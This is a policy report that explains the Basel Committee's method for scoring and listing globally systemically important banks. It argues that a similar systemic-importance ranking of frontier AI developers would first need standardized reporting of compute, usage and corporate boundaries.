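# Standardized Reporting as a Precondition for Ranking AI Developers by Systemic Importance

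## How global banks are scored and listed

Bank supervisors rank the world's largest banks every year by systemic importance, roughly how much damage a bank's failure would do outside the bank. They can do this because the banks all report the same defined quantities on a common form. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no common form, and there appears to be no official ranking of them by systemic importance. The bank procedure is the closest working model for such a ranking, and most of it is simple arithmetic.

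### Where the list came from

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and panic spread to firms and countries that had little to do with it. Governments then rescued several other large institutions with public money. Some firms were still so large or so entangled with others that their collapse could take down part of the financial system. The rescues also gave managers and lenders reason to expect more bailouts and therefore to take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard.

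The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) trace the annual data collection to a decision by the G20, the forum of the world's major economies, to develop a method for judging a financial institution's importance to the world system using both quantitative and qualitative indicators. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that reports to the G20, published its recommendations and timetable in October 2010. In November 2011, it published policy measures against systemic risk and moral hazard and, in the same publication, named the first group of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs (FSB, 2025). It has revised the list every November since, using new data.

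The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors and central banks, designs the scoring method and calculates the scores. The FSB publishes the list after consulting the Committee and national authorities. In 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) approved that year's results on 2 October and submitted them to the FSB, which issued the list in November. National authorities, rather than either of these bodies, regulate the banks directly and apply the consequences of being listed.

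The FSB's public list sorts banks into five groups, called buckets, but does not rank them individually. The Committee publishes the scores, which give a finer ordering, on a dashboard going back to 2014.

### Five categories, thirteen indicators

The Committee judges a bank's importance on five criteria. The simplest is size, since the failure of a bigger bank would do more damage. Cross-border activity indicates how far that damage would spread to other countries. Interconnectedness measures how much the bank owes other financial firms and how much it holds in claims on them. Substitutability concerns services such as payments and custody (holding securities for clients), which customers might struggle to get quickly from another provider. Complexity covers holdings that would make a failed bank slow and costly to unwind.

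Each category contains one to four indicators, thirteen in all. An indicator is a defined quantity, and its sum over all the scored banks is the sample total. The table gives the sample totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. The last column, calculated for this report, shows one percent of each total.

| Category | Indicator | Sample total, end-2024 (€ billion) | One percent of the total (€ billion) |
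|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 112,282 | 1,123 |
| Cross-border activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 26,525 | 265 |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 21,778 | 218 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 11,305 | 113 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 11,117 | 111 |
| | Securities outstanding | 20,204 | 202 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 227,864 | 2,279 |
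| | Payments | 3,448,906 | 34,489 |
| | Underwriting of debt and equity | 9,105 | 91 |
| | Trading volume: fixed income | 242,670 | 2,427 |
| | Trading volume: equities and other securities | 250,876 | 2,509 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (face value) | 715,872 | 7,159 |
| | Level 3 assets | 756 | 7.6 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 4,445 | 44 |

The two trading-volume rows are halves of a single indicator. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree privately instead of through an exchange. Level 3 assets are holdings that a bank must value with its own models because they have no observable market price.

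Total payments are more than 4,500 times total Level 3 assets, so the sum of a bank's raw figures would be almost entirely payments. The Committee avoids this by turning every figure into a share.

### From a share to a score

The formula for one indicator is:

**indicator score = (the bank's figure ÷ the sample total) × 10,000**

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. For example, a bank had total exposures of €4,491 billion at the end of 2024. Dividing that by €112,282 billion gives a share of 4%, so the bank scores 400 basis points on that indicator. Size has only one indicator, so the bank's size score is also 400. In the other categories, the Committee first combines the shares of the individual indicators. It then averages the five category scores and rounds the result to a whole basis point.

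A bank becomes a G-SIB at a score of 130. The example bank's 400 points for size are weighted at one fifth, so they add 80 to its final score. To reach 130, it needs about 250 more points in total across the other four categories.

The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, so this category can add at most 100 points to the final score. A bank that dominated custody and payments but did little else would therefore stay below the cut-off. The cap can also change a bank's bucket. Suppose a bank scores 400 for size, 250 for cross-border activity, 300 for interconnectedness, 350 for complexity and 900 for substitutability. Its average would be 440 without the cap, but capping substitutability at 500 reduces the average to 360 and moves the bank down one bucket.

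Each score is a share of the sample's total, so a bank's result depends on what the other banks report. The sample's total exposures were €104,258 billion at the end of 2023. If a bank had exposures of €4,491 billion at the end of both 2023 and 2024, its size score would have fallen from 431 to 400 because the rest of the sample grew. The totals also include banks that are not G-SIBs, such as Lloyds and Capital One in the end-2024 sample.

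By contrast, the Committee fixed the cut-off and the bucket boundaries at end-2012, with each bucket 100 points wide. Banks in higher buckets must hold more capital, from an extra 1.0% of risk-weighted assets in bucket 1 to an extra 3.5% in bucket 5. Supervisors may also use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates.

### The November 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, based on data for the end of 2025. It contains the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, as Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported. The 2024 list also had the same members.

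Two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas of France rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) also reports both moves. The table draws on the fullest account of the membership, *三菱UFJ、G-SIBの区分が2から1に下がる FSBが2026年のリストを公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

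| Bucket | Score range | Banks in 2025 | Banks in 2026 | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 1 | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 4 | 5 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 9 | 7 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
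| 1 | 130–229 | 15 | 16 | MUFG, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui, Bank of Communications and twelve others |

According to 日本時事新聞, the FSB attributed the moves mainly to real changes in the banks' business, and the complexity category contributed most to the movement in scores. The sample total for over-the-counter derivatives rose from €715,872 billion to €752,543 billion over the year, about 5%. A bank whose derivatives book stayed the same size would therefore have lost nearly 5% of its score on that indicator.

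In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on how it assesses G-SIBs. On the same day it issued final amendments against window dressing, the practice of shrinking an activity around the reporting date to lower the reported figure. Fifteen years after the first list, supervisors are still working to ensure that reported figures reflect banks' normal activity.

### The same arithmetic for AI developers

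The share formula can be used outside banking. Dividing a quantity by its total cancels the unit, so the Committee can average a share of payments with a share of hard-to-value assets. A share of computing work could be averaged with a share of users in the same way. The difficulty lies in the quantities themselves.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Legal definitions vary, so a company can be a frontier developer under one law but not another.

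A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those numbers by repeatedly running data through the model, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model. To use round, invented figures, a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and ten thousand such chips running continuously for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25.

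Inference compute is the FLOP used to run a trained model, whether to answer users' questions or to carry out tasks for the developer's own staff. A training run ends, so its total can be attached to a particular model, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so an inference figure means little without a stated period. Bank reporting already includes a similar mix, with total exposures measured at a point in time and payments added up over a year.

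Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A developer may offer the model in its own chat application, sell access to other companies that build products on it, supply it through a cloud provider, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. A count of public users would not include this use.

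Suppose three hypothetical developers report training compute of 6, 3 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP for the same year. The sample total is 10^27 FLOP, so they score 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 basis points. The banks' cut-off of 130 basis points would be too low to be useful here. In a sample of about 77 equal-sized banks, each would score 130, so in a large sample that score indicates a fairly important bank. A dozen equal-sized AI developers would score 833 each, and all of them would pass the cut-off. A ranking of AI developers could use the same formula but would need its own thresholds.

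The example with three invented numbers also assumed nearly everything that the banks' common reporting form is meant to ensure. It assumed that the developers meant the same thing by training compute, including whether failed runs and small experiments count, and that they reported for the same period. It also assumed that someone knew there were three developers and that none had left anything out. Before anyone could choose a formula and score AI developers as the Basel Committee scores banks, someone would have to decide what developers must report, in what terms and to whom.

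## How bank figures are collected, checked and published

Every year, the Basel Committee updates its instructions to banks on what to report, in what terms and to whom. The version for the end-2025 exercise was published on 20 January 2026 and is 59 pages long. The first version, for end-2012, had 29 pages, according to the Committee's index. The instructions come with a reporting template, an Excel workbook. The November 2026 list was based on the figures that banks entered in it.

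### The workbook

The workbook has a single data sheet. Each data item has a code, such as GSIB1074 for assets under custody, that stays the same even if the item moves to a different row in a later year. Readers can therefore use the code to match items across years.

Cell colours in the workbook show who fills in what. Banks must complete the yellow cells, and supervisors complete the red ones. Green cells hold optional comments or data that a bank supplies on a "best-efforts" basis, meaning as well as its systems allow. The Basel Committee forbids banks from altering the sheet or copying it into a new file, because changes could make the workbook unusable when the Committee combines the returns.

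Thirteen sections of the sheet supply the data for the thirteen indicators, and most indicators draw on several cells. Total exposures uses fifteen cells, some of which count only in part. For example, a promise to lend that the bank can cancel at any time without notice counts at 10% of its face value, so €100 billion of such promises adds €10 billion to the bank's total exposures.

Other rows do not affect the calculated score. The ancillary indicators include retail deposits, revenue and the number of countries in which the group operates. Supervisors may consult them when deciding whether to override a bank's score. A few other ancillary items are for long-term monitoring. The memorandum items help the Committee decide whether to change the method. They currently include month-end values and daily averages for many indicators, which the Committee added while working on measures against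 window dressing.

This arrangement lets the Committee study a new measure for years before it affects anyone's capital requirement. The Committee also removes items from the form, and for end-2025 it dropped thirteen, including payments in Brazilian reals and Russian roubles. From end-2026, payments in Swedish krona will move from the payments indicator to the ancillary items, a change the Committee announced a year ahead. A template for AI developers could likewise try out a doubtful measure, such as a count of people who reach a model through another company's product, before scoring anyone on it.

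### Where a bank begins and ends

A large bank is a group of many legal entities in many countries. For the G-SIB exercise, it reports as if it were one company and cancels out dealings between those entities. Accountants call this consolidation. Without it, a bank could look larger because one subsidiary had lent money to another.

A bank counts its insurance subsidiaries in full for six indicators: total exposures, assets and liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding, over-the-counter derivatives and Level 3 assets. For the other seven, it follows the supervisors' capital rules on how to include subsidiaries, under which it may count only the value of its investment in the insurer.

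The Basel Committee gives a small worked example. Bank A has assets of €40, including a €3 stake in insurer B and a €1 loan to it. Insurer B has assets of €20, of which €3 are dealings with Bank A. Adding the two balance sheets gives €60. The right answer is €53:

**40 + (20 − 3) − 3 − 1 = 53**

The simple sum is 13% too high, although every figure in it is correct. An AI developer that belongs to a larger technology group would need a similar rule about which of the group's activities to include.

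### What counts as a payment

The payments indicator seems simple, but nearly every term in its definition needs a further rule. It covers twelve months of payments in twelve currencies. The bank reports cash payments it sent through large-value payment systems, the networks that banks use for big transfers, and payments it sent through another bank acting as its agent.

The bank counts only outgoing payments. It includes payments made for customers as well as its own, whatever their purpose, but excludes payments to other members of its group. A payment made through a retail system, the kind that handles salaries and household bills, counts only if it later passes through a large-value system.

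Two banks that owe each other money may settle by transferring only the difference, which is called netting. For wholesale payments, a bank must still report the full outgoing amount, except for payments through Continuous Linked Settlement (CLS), a system for settling currency trades. For CLS, the bank reports what it actually pays in. The following table applies these rules to invented transactions.

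| Transaction | Amount the bank reports (€ million) |
|---|---|
| A customer sends €10 million to another bank through a large-value system | 10 |
| The bank receives €15 million through the same system | 0 |
| The bank sends €50 million to its own subsidiary | 0 |
| The bank owes another bank €80 million, is owed €70 million, and settles the difference through a large-value system | 80 |
| The bank sends €5 million through an agent bank | 5 |
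| The bank pays €2 million in salaries entirely through a retail system | 0 |
| The bank settles €300 million of currency trades by paying a net €20 million into CLS | 20 |
| **Total** | **115** |

A second bank with identical business might include the money it received and the transfer to its subsidiary. Although both banks would be reporting only real transactions, the second would report €180 million, and its payments score would be more than 50% higher than the first bank's.

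If a bank cannot separate out its intragroup payments, the Basel Committee lets it report a known overestimate, provided it discloses this in a comment. Banks may record payments by trade date or settlement date, as long as they are consistent from one period to the next, but they should use the settlement date if they have both. The definition is long but still leaves some differences between banks, many of which the Committee knows about.

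AI usage figures would raise similar questions. For instance, when a customer accesses a developer's model through a cloud provider, both companies might count the same use.

### Dates and currencies

Banks' financial years end on different dates, and the end-2025 exercise accepts any year-end from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Canada's large banks close their books at the end of October and Japan's at the end of March, so the sample totals combine balances measured five months apart. Supervisors may let a bank with a June year-end report its end-December position instead.

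Payments, underwriting and trading volume cover a full year, and a bank that merged with another during that year reports the combined flows of both. A difference of five months could change the ranking of an AI developer whose computing capacity is growing quickly, though it may matter little for the balance sheet of an established bank.

Each supervisor chooses the currency in which its banks report and is supposed to keep it the same from year to year. The Committee publishes a common set of exchange rates. Under its method, all thirteen indicator values are converted into euros at the 31 December rate, even if the bank's financial year ended in another month. For the payments indicator, a bank first converts its figures in twelve currencies into a single currency, using either the year's average rates or a consistent series of daily rates.

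Common exchange rates prevent a bank from choosing a favorable one, but they cannot remove the effect of currency movements. Suppose a US bank reports total exposures of $4,400 billion in two consecutive years. If a euro costs $1.00 in the first year and $1.10 in the second, the bank's exposures fall from €4,400 billion to €4,000 billion without any change in its business. How far its score falls depends on how many other banks in the sample report in dollars.

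### Checks, estimates and zeros

A checks column in the workbook flags errors as the bank types. If someone enters "n/a", it displays "No text please". It also flags forbidden negative numbers, empty cells and some contradictions. For example, a bank separately reports its holdings of other financial firms' shares and the short positions that offset them, and the offset cannot exceed the holdings. An indicator total appears only when all the cells used to calculate it are free of errors.

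A zero in a spreadsheet can come from a blank cell, an unknown amount or a true absence of business. A bank that enters zero must therefore also select "Confirmed zero" from a menu, and it may do so only if it has none of the activity in question. A bank that lacks exact data may give its best estimate. It then selects "Estimated value" and briefly explains the method.

As an exception to its own rule, the Basel Committee lets a bank that knows its total holdings of other financial firms' securities, but not the breakdown by type, enter the total in one row and zeros in the others. The bank must list in a comment which types the total covers. The indicator is still correct, but anyone who does not read the comment will get the wrong breakdown.

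In one passage of the instructions, the Committee also allows banks to report memorandum items on a best-efforts basis if necessary. In another, it makes the same items mandatory unless it has explicitly stated otherwise. In practice, this probably means that a bank must report a figure but may estimate it.

The workbook's checks can detect a missing or impossible figure, but not a plausible wrong one. The Committee therefore expects each bank to have its own process for validating every item, and it provides space to explain large changes since the previous year. The cross-border indicators use statistics that international banks already report to their central banks every quarter. The derivatives total should agree with figures that banks supply for another statistical series, so a supervisor can compare the two. AI developers have no comparable history of standard statistical reporting,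 so there would be much less data to check a first template against.

### From the bank to the public list

The Committee and its Secretariat collect data from banks only through national supervisors. Each bank sends its completed workbook to its supervisor, which forwards the raw data to the Secretariat as confidential material. Questions also go through the supervisors. If an answer might affect banks in other countries, national authorities coordinate with the Secretariat to keep the advice consistent.

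This route lets the Committee rely on authorities that already know the banks and may have legal power over them. It also makes the quality of the global figures depend on the work of many national offices.

Separately from the confidential return, banks publish their thirteen indicator values, including the two halves of trading volume. Under the Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures*, in the version effective 1 January 2027, a bank may choose the layout and uses its own currency, but the figures must match those it gave its supervisor. National authorities may also require it to publish the full breakdown. The public normally sees only the total for exposures, which supervisors receive broken down into fifteen cells.

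For a bank whose financial year matches the calendar year, the end-2025 exercise ran as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The bank's reporting date |
| 20 January 2026 | The Committee publishes the instructions |
| 30 April 2026 | Deadline for the bank to publish its indicators, four months after year-end |
| June to August 2026 | Data quality review |
| 31 July 2026 | Deadline for a revised template if the bank has restated its public figures |
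| August 2026 | Calculation of the scores |
| November 2026 | The FSB publishes the list |

A bank with a March year-end has until 31 July to publish, which is also the deadline for restatements. Newly included banks may also take until July in their first year. The Basel Committee approves the results after they are calculated and before the list is published.

A correction made during the summer review can change other banks' scores. Suppose one bank finds that it has overstated its Level 3 assets by €10 billion. Based on the end-2024 total, the denominator would fall from €756 billion to €746 billion. The indicator score of another bank with €40 billion of these assets would rise from 529 to 536 basis points, although its own figure had not changed. Its final score would rise by only about half a basis point, but that could matter to a bank just below a boundary.

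The review continues after most banks have published their figures, so the published figures may differ from those used in the scores. According to the Basel Committee, the differences have typically been too small to affect any bank's bucket. Banks must disclose the accurate figures in the financial quarter after the Committee finalises the scores.

When the FSB issues its list, the Basel Committee publishes data used to calculate the banks' scores. In November 2025 it released the sample totals and the individual banks' indicators (Basel Committee, 2025). A reader can use these with the published exchange rates and instructions to reproduce most of a bank's score.

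Gathering the banks' figures still takes some work because each bank publishes them in its own place and layout. The workbook has entries for the disclosure's exact web address, its language and, if the figures are in a longer report, the page number. In December 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) proposed a standard machine-readable format for banks' regulatory disclosures, which would make them easier to combine. It asked for comments by 5 March 2026.

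### Which banks report

The main sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, and their figures form the sample totals. The Committee adds any bank that was a G-SIB the year before but is no longer in the top 75. National authorities can also use their judgement to include a bank.

The additional sample contains every other bank with exposures above €200 billion. KBC of Belgium and Nationwide of the United Kingdom were among them at the end of 2024. These banks report and publish the same indicators, but the Committee does not score them or add their figures to the totals.

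The authorities collect figures from some banks outside the top 75, even though these figures do not enter the calculation, because they need some information about those banks to know that they have found the top 75. A bank that grows into the main sample will also have filled in the form before. The reporting threshold is based on total exposures, which banks already calculate for other rules, so a bank can tell whether it must report without first completing the whole template.

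An AI ranking would need a similar entry test. The test would have to be simple enough for a company to apply before doing the full measurement, with a threshold low enough to include developers that might belong in the scored group.

### What is compulsory, and where

According to the Basel Committee, participation in parts of the G-SIB exercise is voluntary in certain jurisdictions, although descriptions of the exercise often imply that every bank must answer every question. The Committee only expects a high level of participation. If a bank does not provide data, its supervisor must estimate the values from public information.

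The form requires banks to fill in the "mandatory" yellow cells. Whether a bank breaks the law by leaving one empty depends on the country, because the Committee's standards bind banks only once national or regional authorities have put them into their own rules.

When a bank's return is missing, the estimation rule keeps the bank in the totals so that its absence doesn't inflate every other bank's share. The rule works only because large banks publish detailed accounts. A supervisor estimating a private AI developer's inference compute would often have far less information.

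The European Union gave the disclosure rules legal force through Commission Implementing Regulation 1030/2014, which applied directly in every member state without separate national legislation. The regulation set a uniform template for the indicator values and required global systemically important institutions, the EU's term for G-SIBs, to publish them within four months of the financial year-end. The Commission repealed the regulation in 2021 and moved the requirements into the EU's general disclosure rules for banks.

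In the United States, the Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in total assets to file form FR Y-15, the Systemic Risk Report, every quarter. Large foreign banks file it for their US operations. The form covers the Basel indicators and other information the Federal Reserve wants for its own purposes, including the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from professional lenders who can withdraw it quickly.

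The Federal Reserve uses the data to calculate each US G-SIB's capital surcharge in two ways. The first follows the Basel method. The second replaces the substitutability category with short-term wholesale funding and generally produces a higher surcharge. The bank must meet the higher of the two. A national authority can therefore use the common indicators and still set stricter rules, as long as it supplies the figures that the international method needs.

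Countries can change their thresholds for domestic reasons. Section 165, the provision of US law behind the Federal Reserve's stricter standards for large banks, originally covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress later raised that figure to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to those with at least $100 billion (proposed rule, Federal Register, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its new G-SIB surcharge framework (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

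Banks report the same core figures under rules that differ by jurisdiction. A US bank reports four times a year and a European bank may report only once, but the Committee can still take one year-end figure from each and add them together.

### The changes proposed in October 2026

The changes in the Basel Committee's consultation of 16 October 2026 are still proposals, but the window-dressing amendments of the same day are final.

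One proposed change would raise the reporting threshold for the additional sample from €200 billion to €350 billion. According to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, this could remove 24 banks, or 60% of the additional sample, which implies that the sample now contains about 40. None of these banks counts towards the sample totals, so removing 24 would leave every G-SIB score unchanged.

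The argument for the change is that these banks must complete a long form though they are unlikely to reach the list soon. The public would lose comparable figures on fairly large banks, and supervisors would get less warning of one that was growing fast. On balance, the loss looks modest for banks, because their positions near the top of the table change slowly. A similarly high threshold would be harder to justify in an industry where a company can become important within a year or two.

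A more contentious proposal would have the G-SIB method count the European banking union as one jurisdiction. The union is the group of EU countries, including the whole euro area, whose large banks share a supervisor, the European Central Bank, and a common system for dealing with bank failures, the Single Resolution Mechanism.

Cross-jurisdictional claims include what borrowers in other countries owe a bank and what the bank's foreign offices have lent locally. If someone in another country has guaranteed a loan, the bank assigns it to the guarantor's country, because that is where the final risk lies. A French bank's loan to an Italian company is ordinarily a foreign claim, but it becomes domestic if the European banking union counts as one jurisdiction.

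Suppose a French bank has €600 billion of foreign claims, half of them on borrowers elsewhere in the banking union. Under the ordinary definition, its score on this indicator is 226 basis points, based on the end-2024 total of €26,525 billion. Excluding the claims within the union reduces that score to 113. The indicator has a weight of 10%, so the bank's final score falls by about 11 basis points. A similar reduction in its cross-border liabilities would lower the final score further.

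The effect is about this large for at least one real bank. Mok (2026) reported in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* that the consultation could cement what the article calls preferential treatment for European banks. This treatment already exists in a limited form. EU law provides for a second score that excludes activity within the banking union, and in 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to recognise 66% of the resulting reduction when it assigns G-SIBs based there to buckets. Walker reported that BNP Paribas's surcharge nevertheless rose to 2% in the November 2026 assessment.

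Supporters of the single-jurisdiction treatment argue that borders matter in this method because they make a bank's failure harder to manage. Within the banking union, one resolution system now handles much of the work of managing a failure. The method does not count a US bank's loans to borrowers in another state as foreign, so supporters see no reason to count a French bank's loans to borrowers in Italy as foreign.

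Opponents can point out that the banking union still has no common deposit insurance and that governments may want to keep a failing bank's money inside their own borders. They can also object on competitive grounds, since other countries' banks get no comparable discount.

A full change of definition could even raise those banks' scores. If it removed €2,500 billion of claims from the sample total, a US bank with €1,000 billion of foreign claims would go from 377 to 416 basis points on the indicator, which would add about four points to its final score. The 2022 arrangement avoids this by adjusting only the European banks' bucket assignments.

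The Committee already asks banks, in its memorandum items, for several cross-border figures calculated as though the banking union were one country. Banks elsewhere must report these figures too, because under this treatment a loan from a US bank's Paris branch to a German customer would count as local business. A bank whose systems cannot make the distinction may enter its ordinary figure, but must explain the limitation and comment on whether it could change its systems for a later exercise.

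## Why a ranking needs complete and comparable figures

The bank exercise takes a long manual, a chain of national supervisors and a summer of checking. An AI ranking might seem to need far less, since there are only a few frontier developers and many readers could name most of them. The case for starting with a common form rests on four premises:

- A share needs a total.
- A total needs a figure from every large firm.
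- Nobody can add those figures up unless they follow one definition, cover one period and come from the same kind of reporting unit.
- Firms will not supply such figures reliably unless someone requires them to.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute for any ranking built on shares, but the evidence on how companies would behave is mixed.

### What one missing figure does

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, use 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute. The table shows their scores in basis points when B reports correctly, when it reports only half its compute, and when it reports nothing.

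| Developer | Actual compute | B reports 30 | B reports 15 | B reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4,000 | 4,706 | 5,714 |
| B | 30 | 3,000 | 1,765 | No score |
| C | 20 | 2,000 | 2,353 | 2,857 |
| D | 10 | 1,000 | 1,176 | 1,429 |

When B reports 15, it falls from second place to third, behind C. The other three developers' scores rise, although their own figures are correct. If the cut-off were 1,100, D would join the list because of B's error. The Basel Committee gives the same warning about corrections to banks' figures.

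Leaving out a fraction *m* of the true total multiplies every other developer's score by 1 ÷ (1 − *m*). Omitting a firm with 1% of the compute raises the other scores by about 1%, which hardly matters, but omitting B, with 30%, raises them by 43%. A ranking can therefore leave out small firms, as the bank sample does, but not large ones.

When a ranking combines indicators, one developer's missing figure can change the order of the others. With a single indicator, A, C and D stay in the right order, and sorting the raw figures gives that order without a total. But suppose the ranking averages scores for compute and users, and A, B, C and D have 32, 40, 10 and 18 units of users. C scores 2,000 for compute and 1,000 for users, an average of 1,500. D scores 1,000 and 1,800, an average of 1,400, so C ranks above D. If B withholds its user count, the total for users drops from 100 to 60, which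 raises C's average to 1,833 and D's to 2,000. D then ranks above C, even though both reported accurately.

Dividing by fixed reference amounts instead of the sample total would prevent B's failure to report from changing the other scores. But the reference amounts determine how much each indicator counts, and someone who did not know the industry's totals would be partly guessing at those weights. The amounts would also go out of date quickly.

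### One definition and one date

Figures that developers already publish often cannot be added together. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Only two releases met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. Some of the others gave a number, such as hours of chip time or a compute budget, which may be useful to a reader of that one report but came with too little detail about the method or the stage of training it covered to be of much use in a sum.

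Reporting dates matter more for AI developers than for banks because developers can grow much faster. The bank sample's total exposures grew by 7.7% in 2024, so a typical bank that reported three months early would have looked about 2% too small. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the independent research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1,743,000 a year later. At a steady growth rate, it would have had about 1,196,000 at the end of September 2025. If OpenAI had reported that figure while other developers reported their December figures, it would have dropped from first place to a near tie with Anthropic for second.

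### What counts as one developer

The reporting unit is the organisation whose activities a single return covers. For a bank, it is the whole group. For AI, it could be the laboratory that trains the models, the corporate group that owns the laboratory, or the developer together with the partners that run its models.

Compute shared between subsidiaries of the same group is easy to account for. If one subsidiary owns a data centre and another trains models in it, the group should count the compute once, much as a bank cancels out loans between its own subsidiaries.

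Choosing a reporting unit is harder for conglomerates. The next table compares two units for the end of 2025, using median estimates from Epoch AI's explorer and its methodology, *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The scores apply the banks' share formula to these five companies only. The wider unit includes all the AI chips that Google or Meta had running, plus an estimate of what Meta rented. The other three companies have the same figure under both units.

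| Developer | Laboratory (H100 equivalents) | Score | Wider group (H100 equivalents) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2,845 | 1,743,000 | 1,985 |
| Google DeepMind, or Google | 1,583,000 | 2,584 | 3,420,000 | 3,896 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1,942 | 1,190,000 | 1,356 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, or Meta | 996,000 | 1,626 | 1,811,000 | 2,063 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 1,004 | 615,000 | 701 |

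Counting the AI chips of whole companies, instead of only those their AI labs use, moves Google to first place and OpenAI from first to third, even though the number of chips in use stays the same. Neither measure is obviously right. Google's wider figure includes chips that serve its advertising and search businesses, as well as chips it rents to other companies such as Anthropic, which would be counted once for Google and again for the renter. Counting only the chips DeepMind uses avoids both problems, but outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's working AI chips, and concedes that the line between frontier AI and the rest of the business is not clean.

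Public accounts also do not reliably separate AI spending from other costs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.76 billion of spending on "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Most of that was probably shared AI research, but the figure also includes philanthropy, human resources and legal costs. A workable reporting form would probably ask for the group total, the part used for frontier AI and the part rented to others, and ask the developer to explain how it divided them.

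Compute used by cloud partners is also hard to attribute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models that Anthropic or OpenAI trained, and run those models in their own data centres. Epoch AI followed each developer's accounting. Anthropic paid for the compute behind these sales and booked all the revenue, so Epoch AI counted that compute as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI left that compute out of OpenAI's total. This choice may shift the estimates by 10% to 25%.

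That is a defensible way to estimate who controls the chips, but it would measure importance poorly. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of that revenue. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft still depends on it as much as before. A template would need its own rule for counting hosted models, so that a new contract did not change a developer's apparent size.

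### Companies rather than models

Adding up a company's notices for individual large models would be a bad guide to its size, although it would let a regulator avoid some of these questions. Suppose a rule requires a notice for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developer E trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and files one notice. Developer F trains eight models with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP each and files none, although it has used 3.6 times as much training compute.

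Adding up notices can also overstate a developer's total training compute, because developers often build several products on one base model. If the base took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and each of three products added 0.2 × 10^26, the true total is 5.6 × 10^26. Three notices that each included the base would add up to 15.6 × 10^26. A notice filed when training ends also omits the compute the developer later uses to run the model.

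In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose entity-based regulation, in which rules for frontier AI apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. Their illustrative clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They suggest that lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

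Many proposals use training compute to decide which models a law covers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more compute to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. After that, training compute was a weaker guide to what a model could do. It was also harder to define, because developers had to decide whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate training data.

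Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law can define a new model, because developers adjust existing models, combine them and surround them with other software. A definition that counted every small change would require a new disclosure each time, but a looser one could miss an important change. They would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. Some dangers, such as a thief stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems, do not come from any one model's properties.

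They write about regulating risk and do not propose a ranking, but the argument is, if anything, stronger for a ranking. When a developer fails or has to shut down, its customers can lose access to all its hosted models at once, so its importance depends on all of them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer might split itself into several companies to keep each below the spending threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with so few firms. This reply seems right for outright evasion, but it is less helpful for honest disagreement over where to draw the line between DeepMind and Google.

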